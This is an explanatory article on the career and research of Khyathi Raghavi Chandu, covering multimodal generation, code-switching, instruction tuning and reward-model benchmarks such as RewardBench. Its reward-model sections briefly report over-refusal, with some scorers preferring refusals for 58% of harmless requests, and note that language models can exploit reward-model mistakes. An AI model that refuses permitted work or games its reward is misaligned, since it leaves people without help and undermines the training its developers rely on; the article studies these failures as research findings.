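# Khyathi Raghavi Chandu: research career from Carnegie Mellon to the Allen Institute for AI and Mistral AI

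## Education, employers and collaborators

Khyathi Raghavi Chandu is a computer scientist who works on language models and on systems that combine language with images. She took her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then worked at Meta AI and at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. At AI2 she co-wrote RewardBench with eleven other researchers. RewardBench tests the scoring models that developers use to teach language models what people prefer. By June 2025 she was at Mistral AI, a company based in Paris, working on teams that train language models.

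A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. A vision-language model takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Developers rarely release either kind without first fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples so that it can, for example, follow instructions or handle medical questions. They compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

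Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In one common method, people judge which of two answers is better, over many pairs. Developers train a *reward model* to score the preferred answers higher, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The language model can learn the reward model's mistakes, so reward models need to be tested.

### Hyderabad and Carnegie Mellon

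Chandu entered the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad in 2011, according to the institute's profile of her (2022). She worked with Dipti Misra Sharma in her first year, moved on to speech processing, and later worked with Manish Shrivastava. She says a graphics course taught by P. J. Narayanan got her interested in combining language and images, and her first paper, with Sharma, gave her the idea of doing a PhD. An S. N. Bose Scholarship paid for a summer of research at the University of Pennsylvania. She left Hyderabad with a BTech in computer science and a research master's in computational linguistics, according to *Dr. Khyathi Chandu*, an undated biography from Jio Institute.

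At Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, she took a second master's and then a doctorate. The announcement of her April 2021 talk, *Content Anchoring In Multimodal Texts*, describes her as a fifth-year PhD student. That would mean she arrived around autumn 2016, five years after she started at Hyderabad, so the count probably includes the master's. The announcement also mentions an internship at Facebook AI planned for that summer. By the time of the 2022 profile she had the degree and a job, so she finished between the summer of 2021 and the end of 2022.

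In *User:Khyathi Chandu*, a student-era profile on the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Chandu named two advisers, Alan W. Black and Eric Nyberg. The 2021 announcement describes Yonatan Bisk as a close collaborator, and Chandu's homepage lists him as a third adviser. She described her thesis as "multimodal narrative intelligence" in the early profile and as "grounded multimodal long-form generation" on the homepage. Both phrases mean generating text longer than a caption, such as a recipe or a story, from a series of images, while keeping the text tied to what the images show.

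Chandu had also done a good deal of work on code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages within a conversation or a sentence. She told IIIT Hyderabad that she and Black were unsure for a while whether her thesis should be on that or on multimodality. She went with multimodality, which she was more passionate about at the time. So that her code-switching work would not go to waste, she planned a book on the subject with Black, Nyberg and Sunayana Sitaram.

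As a doctoral student, she interned at Apple, Google and Facebook (now Meta). The Google internship was probably in 2020, since the *Invited Talks* list on her website includes a talk at the company's conference for PhD interns that July. A paper on learning image captions from messy web data, written with Piyush Sharma, Radu Soricut and two others, seems to have come from that internship. It was published at a conference in 2022, but she had presented work on the same problem more than a year earlier, in April 2021, according to the talk abstract in Meetup's *Content Anchoring In Multimodal Texts*.

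### Meta and AI2

In 2022 Chandu was a research scientist in conversational AI at Meta AI in California. The paper that best fits that job is on dialogue state tracking, the part of a chatbot that keeps a running estimate of what the user wants. When developers train such a system to handle a new service, such as train bookings, it tends to get worse at the old ones. Hyundong Cho, Andrea Madotto, Chandu and five colleagues recast the task as a series of small questions, each with a worked example, so that a new service closely resembles those the model has already learned. Even a tiny model, with 60 million parameters, improved a lot. Chandu's website lists the paper under May 2023. Its last author, Chinnadhurai Sankar, also organised a workshop with her that year.

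Chandu gave a talk at AI2 in August 2022, though that doesn't show she worked there. By June 2023 she had co-authored, with ten others, a comparison of open datasets for instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses), which also introduced AI2's Tülu models. So she moved to AI2 between the 2022 profile and mid-2023. She worked there in Mosaic, the team of Yejin Choi, who is known for work on common sense in machines.

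The ACL Anthology, the field's archive of conference papers, splits her papers between two entries, *Khyathi Chandu* and *Khyathi Raghavi Chandu*. Together with her own list, they give a fair picture of whom she worked with. Choi is a co-author on at least eight papers, Jack Hessel on seven and Bill Yuchen Lin on six. Faeze Brahman, Abhilasha Ravichander, Peter West and Ximing Lu are also frequent co-authors. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Noah A. Smith and Nathan Lambert were regular collaborators on the projects that built open models.

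Two of those projects were very large. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) released three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text, along with the tools for filtering it. The text came from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias. Commercial developers rarely give details of their training data, which makes it hard for outside researchers to work out how the data shapes a model's abilities and failings. Many "open" models at the time included only the finished weights, which are the numbers a model learns, and code to run them. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) also released the model's training data, training code and evaluation code, so that others could study how it developed.

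Dolma has 36 authors and OLMo has 43. In both lists, Chandu's name appears in a long, roughly alphabetical section, so its position doesn't indicate what she contributed or how much.

Two smaller papers concern agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions with software tools. One is Lumos, whose first author was Da Yin, an AI2 intern from UCLA. Chandu was fourth of seven authors. In Lumos, a planning module breaks a task into subgoals in ordinary language, a grounding module turns each subgoal into specific actions, and an execution module carries those out with tools. The team made its training examples by converting existing worked solutions from several kinds of task into this format. Lumos beat several larger open-source agents on nine datasets, and it beat agents built on GPT models on question answering and web tasks. The comparison used models from 2023, so it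 is now of historical interest. The modular design is of more lasting value because a developer can replace one module without rebuilding the others.

L3GO, by Yutaro Yamada, Chandu and four colleagues, addresses a weakness of earlier image generators, which often couldn't produce a chair with five legs when a user asked for one. Image generators learn from pictures, and nearly all the chairs in pictures have four legs. Yamada and colleagues instead had a language model build the object part by part in a simplified version of the 3D program Blender, where it could correct its attempts. They also made a benchmark of odd but physically possible objects, on which human judges rated L3GO's results above those of the image and 3D generators the team compared. Chandu is the second author, which in this field usually means a substantial share of the work.

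### The move to Mistral

No source gives a date for Chandu's departure from AI2, and the sources that name an employer contradict one another. Her homepage still lists her as a research scientist at AI2, but its last news item dates from December 2023. The Jio Institute biography also places her at AI2, but it follows the homepage so closely that it hardly counts as separate evidence. In June 2026, her profile on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models, still showed only AI2-era groups and papers, the newest from June 2024.

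The Mistral evidence is better because it includes dates. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, June 2025), the paper on Mistral's reasoning model, lists her among 19 core contributors, Mistral's label for the first and smaller group of names in its papers. The list is alphabetical by first name, so again the order doesn't show how much each person contributed.

The front matter of *The 7th Workshop on Narrative Understanding*, dated 4 May 2025, names her as a chair and gives her affiliation as AI2. If that affiliation was current, she moved to Mistral AI within a few weeks in May and June. That seems unlikely, because organisers usually collect affiliations months before a workshop, and a core contributor to a model published in June had probably been at the company for some time. It is safer to date the move between June 2024 and June 2025, most plausibly in late 2024 or early 2025.

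RewardBench and L3GO both appeared in conference proceedings in 2025, but L3GO had been public as a preprint since February 2024, so the publication dates of her AI2 papers are not evidence that she stayed there longer.

The latest dated evidence of her work at Mistral is *Robostral Navigate* (2026), which lists her as a core contributor. The paper came out in July 2026, four months after the company's speech model *Voxtral TTS* (2026). Robostral Navigate is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that steers a robot using a single ordinary camera and conversational instructions (for example, "go past the sofa and stop at the door"). It picks the point in the current image where the robot should go next and the direction it should face on arrival. If the destination is out of view, the model gives a distance and an angle instead. A much smaller model turns that output into a path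 around obstacles. Picking a point in the image instead of giving a distance in metres makes the method less sensitive to the camera's height and type, and the team ran the same model on two very different robots.

The team trained the model entirely in simulation, on about 2.4 million routes. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score and adjusts. The score was $-\max(2, d)$, where $d$ is the walking distance in metres between the robot's final position and the goal. A robot that stops ten metres away scores −10, while any stop within two metres scores −2, so the robot gains nothing by moving closer than that. This stage added about 4% to the success rate.

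On one standard test in unfamiliar buildings, the robot reached its goal in 77.4% of attempts, 5.3 points above the best system with extra cameras or depth sensors. The team calls its 75.1% on a second test a new state of the art, but its own results table lists a rival with several cameras at 76.5%. Robostral Navigate takes more direct routes than that rival and beats every other single-camera system in the comparison.

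### Stated interests and public views

In 2021 Chandu said her goal was seamless communication between people and machines across several media and languages, and she imagined virtual characters that would respond to people appropriately. By the end of 2023 her emphasis had changed. She lists three aims on her homepage. The first is to make language and vision-language models more reliable, above all by reducing hallucinations (confident statements that are false). The second is what she calls multimodal distillation, in which language models and vision-language models help each other improve. The third is to build interactive agents that plan and act in complex tasks, which includes her work on Lumos and L3GO. She also lists alignment among her other interests, along with multilinguality and methods that work while a model is running.

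Her homepage, her list of talks and the Hyderabad profile do not include her views on AI safety and governance. The nine entries in *Invited Talks* are all technical or educational, mostly about generating text from images. The list stops in August 2022, before she worked on reward models, so it is poor evidence of her current views.

Some of the papers she co-wrote take positions. The OLMo team argued that researchers need fully open models to study biases and risks. *The Generative AI Paradox*, by West, Lu, Dziri and eleven colleagues including Chandu, reports experiments in which models could outdo people at producing text or images but did worse than people on questions testing their understanding of such material. The team concluded that analogies with human intelligence call for caution. The papers have 43 and 14 authors respectively, so neither can be taken as a statement of her own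 views.

### Workshops and inclusion work

UC Berkeley selected Chandu for its Rising Stars programme in electrical engineering and computer science in 2020. While at Carnegie Mellon, she won the sixth edition of BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering competition, and edited the university's machine learning blog.

Her service to the field has mostly involved promoting inclusion and running workshops. She co-chaired the academic inclusion committees at ACL's main conference in 2020 and 2021 and at its North American conference in 2022, and helped to organise Widening NLP, a workshop for underrepresented groups in language research, in 2020 and 2021. She also co-edited the proceedings of workshops on the evaluation of generated text in 2022 and 2023, on learning through interaction in 2023, and on narrative understanding in 2024 and 2025.

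The evaluation workshops belong to GEM, a long-running effort to improve how researchers test systems that write. Through GEM, Chandu gained a second group of collaborators outside her employers, including Sebastian Gehrmann, Elizabeth Clark, João Sedoc and Yufang Hou. In *GEMv2*, Gehrmann and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers keep using outdated tests because they want scores comparable with older papers, and offered shared software covering 40 datasets in 51 languages. Chandu had been in the group since its first benchmark paper in 2021, about two years before she arrived at AI2.

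## Grounding, text generation and mixed-language text

Chandu's thesis was on "grounded" generation. In language processing, grounding usually means linking text to something outside it, such as an image or a database. In cognitive science, it means building the shared understanding that speakers need to communicate. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) argued that language-processing research had concentrated on the first sense and largely neglected the second.

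### Labelling a cup and agreeing on one

Suppose a photo shows two cups on a table. A system that draws a box around each one and labels it "cup" has grounded the word in the first sense, but correct labels don't establish which cup a speaker wants. Suppose, then, that two people are sitting at the table. One asks for the cup, the other says "the blue one?", and the first replies "no, the chipped one". When the second person picks it up and gets a nod, they have grounded the word in the second sense. After that, "the chipped one", or just "mine", is enough to identify the cup.

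Chandu and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic grounding. They call this dimension coordination and rank it first among three that most research was missing. In static grounding, a person asks a question, and the system looks up the answer in its data and puts it into words. Everyone assumes the data is correct, so only the link between the question and the data can go wrong. In dynamic grounding, the system asks the person for clarification as many times as necessary before looking anything up.

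The second dimension is the range of knowledge a system needs, which they divide into four stages. The system first has to find the cup, then check that what it has found fits what it already knows about cups. The third stage is common sense. In their example, a person who feels cold and asks for a blue coat wants something warm, not something formal. In the last stage, the system and the person agree on what to call things, even if the names aren't literally correct. If both call a small jug "the cup", that counts as success. This seems reasonable for household objects, but it would be a poor rule for medicines.

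The third dimension is the medium. The paper lists eight properties a conversation can have, such as whether both sides can see the object and whether a speaker can go back and correct something. The list is adapted from one that Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan published in 1991. Existing datasets covered seeing and hearing fairly well but mostly ignored people talking at the same time, turns that arrive out of order (as in a long email thread) and corrections.

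To find out how the field used the word, they collected papers from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned "grounding" in the title or abstract, and they acknowledge that this sample is incomplete. New datasets had multiplied, especially for images, but there was no similar rise for conversations or for agents that act in an environment. Work in more than one language was very rare. A keyword search would miss a paper on clarifying questions that never used the word "grounding", so the results are better evidence of how researchers used the term than of how much they studied shared understanding.

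Based on the three dimensions, they recommend that developers let people give feedback in ordinary language, build tasks around clarifying questions, and find ways to measure how common ground develops during a conversation. Besides collecting many datasets for one task, they propose taking a single dataset through all four stages of knowledge. This would show where a model fails, for example if it can find the cup but can't work out what the person wants it for. They also suggest translating existing datasets as a cheap way to cover more languages. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't test these proposals.

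Chandu later acted on part of it by leading LOWRECORP (2023), a challenge for languages with little data. Participants use a chat interface to discuss a document or an image, then summarise the conversation, so one round of collection produces data for two tasks.

The paper also argues that the cognitive-science definition includes the engineering one as a special case. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a philosophical paper that cites it, separates the two into referential grounding, which connects words to the world, and communicative grounding, which coordinates speakers. The two can interact. For example, two people who see colours differently may have to talk before "the blue one" means the same cup to both. Separating them still seems more accurate, because a system can label objects correctly without a conversation partner, and two people can agree about a cup that exists only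 in a novel. The practical advice doesn't depend on which view is right.

### Recipes and stories from pictures

Chandu's earlier experiments were static by this definition because the system wrote about a series of pictures without being able to ask anyone questions. For *Storyboarding of Recipes*, Chandu, Nyberg and Black (2019) collected 16,441 recipes with 160,479 photos from two how-to websites and trained models to write each recipe from its photos. Their baseline model used the current photo and a summary of the whole series, but it still produced inconsistent text. In one sample, it ended a recipe for baked chicken wings by putting the chicken on the grill and setting it aside.

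They supplied the missing structure with a finite state machine, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. They first sorted the steps of a separate, text-only recipe collection into phases, such as listing ingredients, baking or garnishing. The machine then learned which phases tend to follow which. The best setting had 40 phases and 100 states.

They tried two ways of using it. In one, they fed the machine's probabilities into the decoder, the part of the model that writes the words, so that it had information about how far the recipe had got. In the other, they changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. They ran each generated recipe through the same state machine and compared the result with the real recipe:

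$$D_{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{S} o(s_i[j]) \log \frac{o(s_i[j])}{g(s_i[j])}$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of steps, $S$ is the number of states, and $o$ and $g$ are the probabilities for the original and the generated recipe. The sum is zero when the two structures match and grows as they diverge. Training added this sum to the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words, with a weight that rose gradually from 0 to 1.

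The loss version worked better than the decoder version, which gave most recipes much the same outline, whatever the photos showed. Ten people compared the loss version with the baseline on 20 recipes and preferred it 61% of the time overall and 72.5% of the time for structure. If everyone judged every recipe, that is 122 and 145 out of 200 judgements, so the overall preference is modest. The paper also includes the caveat that "generating an edible recipe needs to be explored".

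The abstract misstates the better model's improvement on METEOR, a measure of how closely the words of a text match a human-written version. It gives a score of 0.31 and an improvement of 0.6, which is impossible because METEOR scores can't be negative. The results table in Chandu and colleagues gives the baseline a score of 0.25, so the improvement is 0.06.

A year later, Chandu, Dong and Black (2020), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tried a simpler way to make generated text coherent. They gathered 46,200 illustrated procedures in ten categories, about three-quarters of them recipes. During training they blanked out one photo at random but still made the model write every step, including the one missing its photo. The model can do well on that step only by using the surrounding photos. If one photo shows oil heating and a later one shows the pan coming off the stove, the missing step is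 probably adding the chicken. This training teaches the model to carry information from step to step, which is a large part of what makes a recipe coherent.

The best version, which blanked more photos as training went on, scored 27.51 on METEOR for recipes (here on a scale of 0 to 100), against 26.72 without blanking. It gained only 0.07 on stories. The authors had expected a smaller effect there, because recipe steps share more words than story sentences do. Its recipe score on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, was 18.66, against 21.64 without blanking, so the evidence that it wrote better recipes is weak.

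The score of 27.51 is higher than the state of the art in visual storytelling, as the abstract claims, but only on recipes, where the leading storytelling model scored 25.62. On stories, that model scored 35.57, higher than both infilling models.

The benefit is clearer when a photo is missing at test time. When the first photo of a recipe was withheld, a model trained on blanks scored 29.7 on BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, and the baseline scored 20.9. However, the baseline's training included no missing photos, and the two models' METEOR scores were nearly equal (27.8 and 27.6).

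In *My Way of Telling a Story* (2019), Prabhumoye, Chandu and colleagues tried to generate stories from pictures in one of five voices, including arrogant, sceptical and enthusiastic. Prabhumoye and Chandu contributed equally. The team had no stories labelled by voice, so they took the voices from a dialogue dataset. The version that altered every word towards the chosen voice produced incoherent fragments such as "it was a lot of a big". The team did no human evaluation.

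Large multimodal models have since made these purpose-built systems obsolete, because one general model can write a fluent recipe or story from a set of photos without training on the task. In *Do Recipes Have Personas?* (2026), simply prompting a language model is the most naive baseline for writing a recipe in a particular creator's style. In *VIS-Ground* (2026), the story is a video that continues as the viewer requests. Structure is still a concern, and one method in *Do Recipes Have Personas?* uses simple statistics about which action follows which to choose the next cooking action, much as the state machine did in 2019.

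### Judging generated text

Satanjeev Banerjee and Alon Lavie introduced METEOR in 2005 to evaluate machine translation. It pairs words in the generated text with words in a human-written reference, and accepts exact matches, different forms of the same word, and synonyms. The original formula is:

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1-0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^{3}\right)$$

$P$ is the share of generated words that have a match, and $R$ is the share of reference words that do. The $m$ matched words form $c$ unbroken runs, so the second factor lowers the score when they are out of order.

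If the reference is "place the chicken on the pan", the sentence "remove the chicken from the pan" scores 0.625 because it matches four of the six words in two runs, even though it gives the opposite instruction. "Nestle each drumstick in a skillet" is a fair paraphrase but scores zero. Stories are even harder to score this way, because five photos of a birthday party could support many good stories and the reference is only one of them.

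Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021), in *The GEM Benchmark*, argued generally against relying on such scores. Chandu was one of several dozen authors, who are listed alphabetically after the first. The team assembled 11 datasets in 18 languages and kept the overlap scores, but added measures of meaning, faithfulness to the source and variety. They also altered some test inputs, for example by adding typing errors or shuffling facts, to test how easily systems fail. They chose not to reduce the results to one ranking. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) likewise treats long texts as needing several metrics.

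The GEM team excluded story generation because its evaluation methods were even less adequate than those for other tasks, and image inputs because they complicate evaluation. Both exclusions applied to the subject of Chandu's thesis. The decision was reasonable, since her own infilling results depend heavily on the choice of metric.

Human judges are an alternative, but reliable ones can be hard to find. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for reliable people to rate summaries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Chandu was tenth of 11 authors. Of 200 workers, 62 failed a basic attention check, and only 12 passed both a qualification test and an endurance task of about an hour. Finding those 12 cost $514, or about $43 each.

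Eight of the 12 finished the main task. Their agreement with one another was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for unscreened workers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But when the team compared the screened workers with experts on 50 questions, the correlation was only 0.03, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4. The 95% interval for the workers ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so they may have matched the experts fairly well or not at all. The team therefore couldn't show that the workers who agreed with one another were also correct.

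In 2024, Marcel Nawrath, Chandu and 14 colleagues, several of them from the crowd-worker study, published a paper on a method that judges a summary by breaking it into small facts. A language model was the best automatic substitute for people at writing those facts. The facts were most useful for ranking short summaries and may help less with longer ones.

### Code-switching

The other thesis subject Chandu considered was code-switching. Language tools are usually built for one language at a time and tend to fail when a Hindi speaker changes to English halfway through a sentence. Data is also scarce, because people mix languages mostly in informal settings.

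Three of the 2018 papers in *Khyathi Chandu* deal with mixed-language text. For one, Chandu, Thomas Manzini and two colleagues collected 59,189 Hindi-English sentences from blogs and gave a language model information about which language the text was in, to help it learn where the language switches. The model reached a perplexity of 19.52, which means it was about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. For another, she and seven colleagues gathered 5,933 factual questions that mix English with Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. The third was an entry in a competition to find the names of people, places and other entities in mixed-language social media posts.

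*Switch Point biased Self-Training* (2021) looked at how to adapt large pretrained models to mixed-language text. It tested several models and found that they did badly at particular switch points, the places where one language gives way to the other. It then used self-training, in which a model labels raw text and learns from its own labels, to make up for a shortage of human labels. Biasing this process towards switch points improved performance at the weak ones and kept overall performance steady or raised it. CodemixedNLP, an open-source toolkit from the same year co-authored by Chandu, collected models and tools for mixed text so that other researchers didn't have to start from scratch. Magistral, developed at Mistral, is instead trained with a reward for keeping to one language.

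### Captions and dialogue in industry

The captioning work with Google co-authors dealt with noisy training data. Web pages often attach short descriptions to images, which gives developers a vast supply of free captions. Many of these descriptions include details that aren't visible in the image, such as a date or a person's name, and a model trained on them learns to make up similar details. Chandu and her four co-authors had the model first predict a skeleton of content words, such as "dog, frisbee, beach", and then write a caption around it. As with the recipe phases, the model generates an outline before the full text, and a developer can inspect the skeleton to see which step caused an error. The 2020 version has "weakly supervised" in its title because the team derived the training labels automatically instead of paying people to write them. Chandu and colleagues cite it among the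 cheaper ways to extend captioning to more languages.

The 60-million-parameter dialogue model from her Meta period had to learn new services without forgetting old ones. It pairs each question about what the user wants with a worked example. To choose the examples, Cho and colleagues trained a separate search model to find past turns in which the user's request had changed in a similar way. For a user moving a train booking to a later time, it might find a turn in which someone moved a restaurant booking. The dialogue model learns to find the answer in the conversation using the example as a guide, so it has less to memorise about each service. The team also used replay, which mixes old dialogues into the training for a new service, and got the best results of the time on measures of continual learning without enlarging the model.

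## Rewards: from judging human preference to checking answers

One of Chandu's first papers at AI2 compared ways of turning a pretrained language model into a useful assistant. Pretraining only teaches a model to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, which corrects this, the model still predicts one token at a time, but only the tokens in the example responses count towards the loss, so it learns to write answers rather than requests.

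### Twelve datasets and a biased judge

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned models of 6.7 to 65 billion parameters on 12 public instruction datasets. Chandu was sixth of 11 authors. People had written some of the datasets, and OpenAI's models had generated much of the rest. No single dataset was best everywhere, as these results for a 13-billion-parameter model show:

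| Training data | Maths | Other languages | Coding | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Worked reasoning (CoT) | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 responses (GPT4-Alpaca) | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| Shared chatbot conversations (ShareGPT) | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets (Tülu) | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The last column is the percentage of 805 open-ended requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to one from an older OpenAI model. The model trained on worked reasoning scored very poorly on this measure, although it was far better at maths than the two highest-scoring models. The scores also had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's responses. Wang and colleagues doubted that this number alone explained GPT-4's preferences, but they concluded that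 preference scores should be only one part of an evaluation.

They named the models trained on the mixture Tülu, after a hybrid camel. The mixture had the best average score across the six tests but came first on only two. The best open model on each test reached, on average, 87% of ChatGPT's score and 73% of GPT-4's. Some developers were then advertising such models as equal to ChatGPT.

### From pairs of responses to a trained model

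Biased preferences are a bigger problem when developers train models on them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with an instruction-tuned model and have it write two responses to each of many prompts. People mark the one they prefer, which is often easier than writing a good response. The developers then make a reward model by copying the instruction-tuned model and adding a layer that outputs a single number.

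Its training relies on a formula for the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other response and $r$ is the reward model's score. If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula gives the preferred response a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, so training to reduce the loss raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both would not change the loss.

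In the last stage, the language model writes new responses and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimisation), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{KL}\left[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without it, the model could move towards strange responses that the reward model has never seen and scores badly.

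All this requires access to the language model's weights, which companies often keep private. In *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) left the large model unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a small adapter model that steers it during generation. Chandu was fifth of 17 authors. At each step, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the large model gives an insult a 60% chance and a polite word 40%, while the adapter gives them 10% and 90%, the combined chance of the insult is about 14%. With GPT-3 as the large model, the probability of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts fell from 19.7% to 2.8%. The same toxicity classifier was used for both the training reward and this measurement, which would tend to overstate the improvement, but human raters also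 found one. On a task that required keywords in a fixed order, GPT-3's success rate rose from 37% to 89%, above GPT-4's 85%.

### RewardBench

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on pairs of responses held back from older preference datasets. Annotators disagree about those pairs so often that reward models reach at most 60 to 70% accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) instead uses pairs with a clear reason to prefer one response, such as a factual error in the other. Chandu was the sixth of its 12 authors.

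Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and wins if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, so guessing gives 50%. The benchmark has four main categories. The last column shows the results for ArmoRM, the best open model in the paper:

| Category | Pairs | What the reward model must distinguish | ArmoRM |
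|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Good responses from clearly weaker ones | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Correct responses from polished ones that miss the point | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | Proper refusals from harmful answers, and helpful answers from needless refusals | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct maths or code from versions with errors | 97.3% |

The overall score also includes the older preference test sets, at half weight.

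Many of the reasoning pairs differ by only a token or two. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that checks whether someone is at least 18. The chosen response contains `return age >= 18` and the rejected one contains `return age > 18`, which is wrong only when the age is exactly 18. A reward model that scores them 2.1 and 1.8 ranks the pair correctly. The preference formula converts that margin to only 57% confidence, but the result counts as much as a correct ranking with 99% confidence.

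RewardBench can also test models that never had a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on preference pairs. They started from the RLHF goal above, worked out what the ideal model would look like for any given reward, and rearranged the result to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

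The score of a response therefore depends on how much more likely it has become since the start of training. $Z(x)$ would take a great deal of computation because it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when a benchmark compares two responses to the same prompt. If training has made the chosen response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, and the chosen response scores higher.

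Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models and found the widest range in reasoning, from 35% accuracy to 97%. Some otherwise strong models also chose polished but wrong responses. Starling-RM-34B got 91% of ordinary instruction-following pairs right, but only 31% of pairs in which the rejected response answered a similar but different request. DPO models varied more and did poorly on the older preference sets. The largest Tülu 2 model scored 52.8% on those sets, barely better than guessing.

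The safety results distinguished reward models that preferred refusals for harmful requests from those that preferred them regardless of harm. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat usually preferred a refusal when the request was harmful, but it also did so for 58% of harmless requests containing alarming words (such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program). UltraRM-13b had the opposite fault. It favoured helpful answers to 95% of the harmless requests, but preferred a refusal for only 18% of a set of dangerous ones. Starling-RM-34B did well on both kinds of request, so a reward model can avoid both faults. A developer would need to know which fault a model has before training on its scores, and an average over the whole category would hide this.

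### Does a high score make a better teacher?

The main objection to RewardBench is that a reward model that can pick the better of two finished responses may still not be good for training language models. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested this. Later in 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a weak positive relationship between accuracy and results after training in a synthetic setting, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different language models. The first result covers only top models, whose scores are close together, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful in general. Together, the two studies suggest that small differences near the top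 of a leaderboard mean little.

One likely reason is that a benchmark's responses come from other models. During training, the reward model scores only what the current language model writes, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on different responses can mislead. Another likely reason is that mistakes vary in their effects. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that some mistakes help a simplified kind of model. If a model often writes mediocre answers and rarely excellent ones, rewarding the mediocre answers accurately can keep it writing them, while scoring them too low pushes it to try others. When Shang and colleagues weighted ranking errors by the harm they do, the new measures usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

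*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, provides the most direct evidence in favour of accuracy tests. Its seven authors include five from the original paper, but not Chandu. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased requests from real users. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The Ties category tests whether the model treats equally good answers alike (for example, "red" and "green" as colours of the rainbow). The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset on refusal that Chandu co-wrote.

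Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt in a range of tests. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The relationship was much weaker when the researchers used 17 reward models to train language models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different model families, even if the reward model had a top score. Benchmark scores are therefore a good guide for picking a reward model to choose among finished responses, and for ruling out bad reward models. For training, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model within their own model family instead of downloading the top-scoring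 one.

By 2026, top scores on the first RewardBench were close to the maximum. The highest-scoring reward model in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which has 70 billion parameters, scored 95.0 on it and 76.5 on RewardBench 2. Overlap with training data is also a problem. The makers of one popular preference dataset had to remove 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

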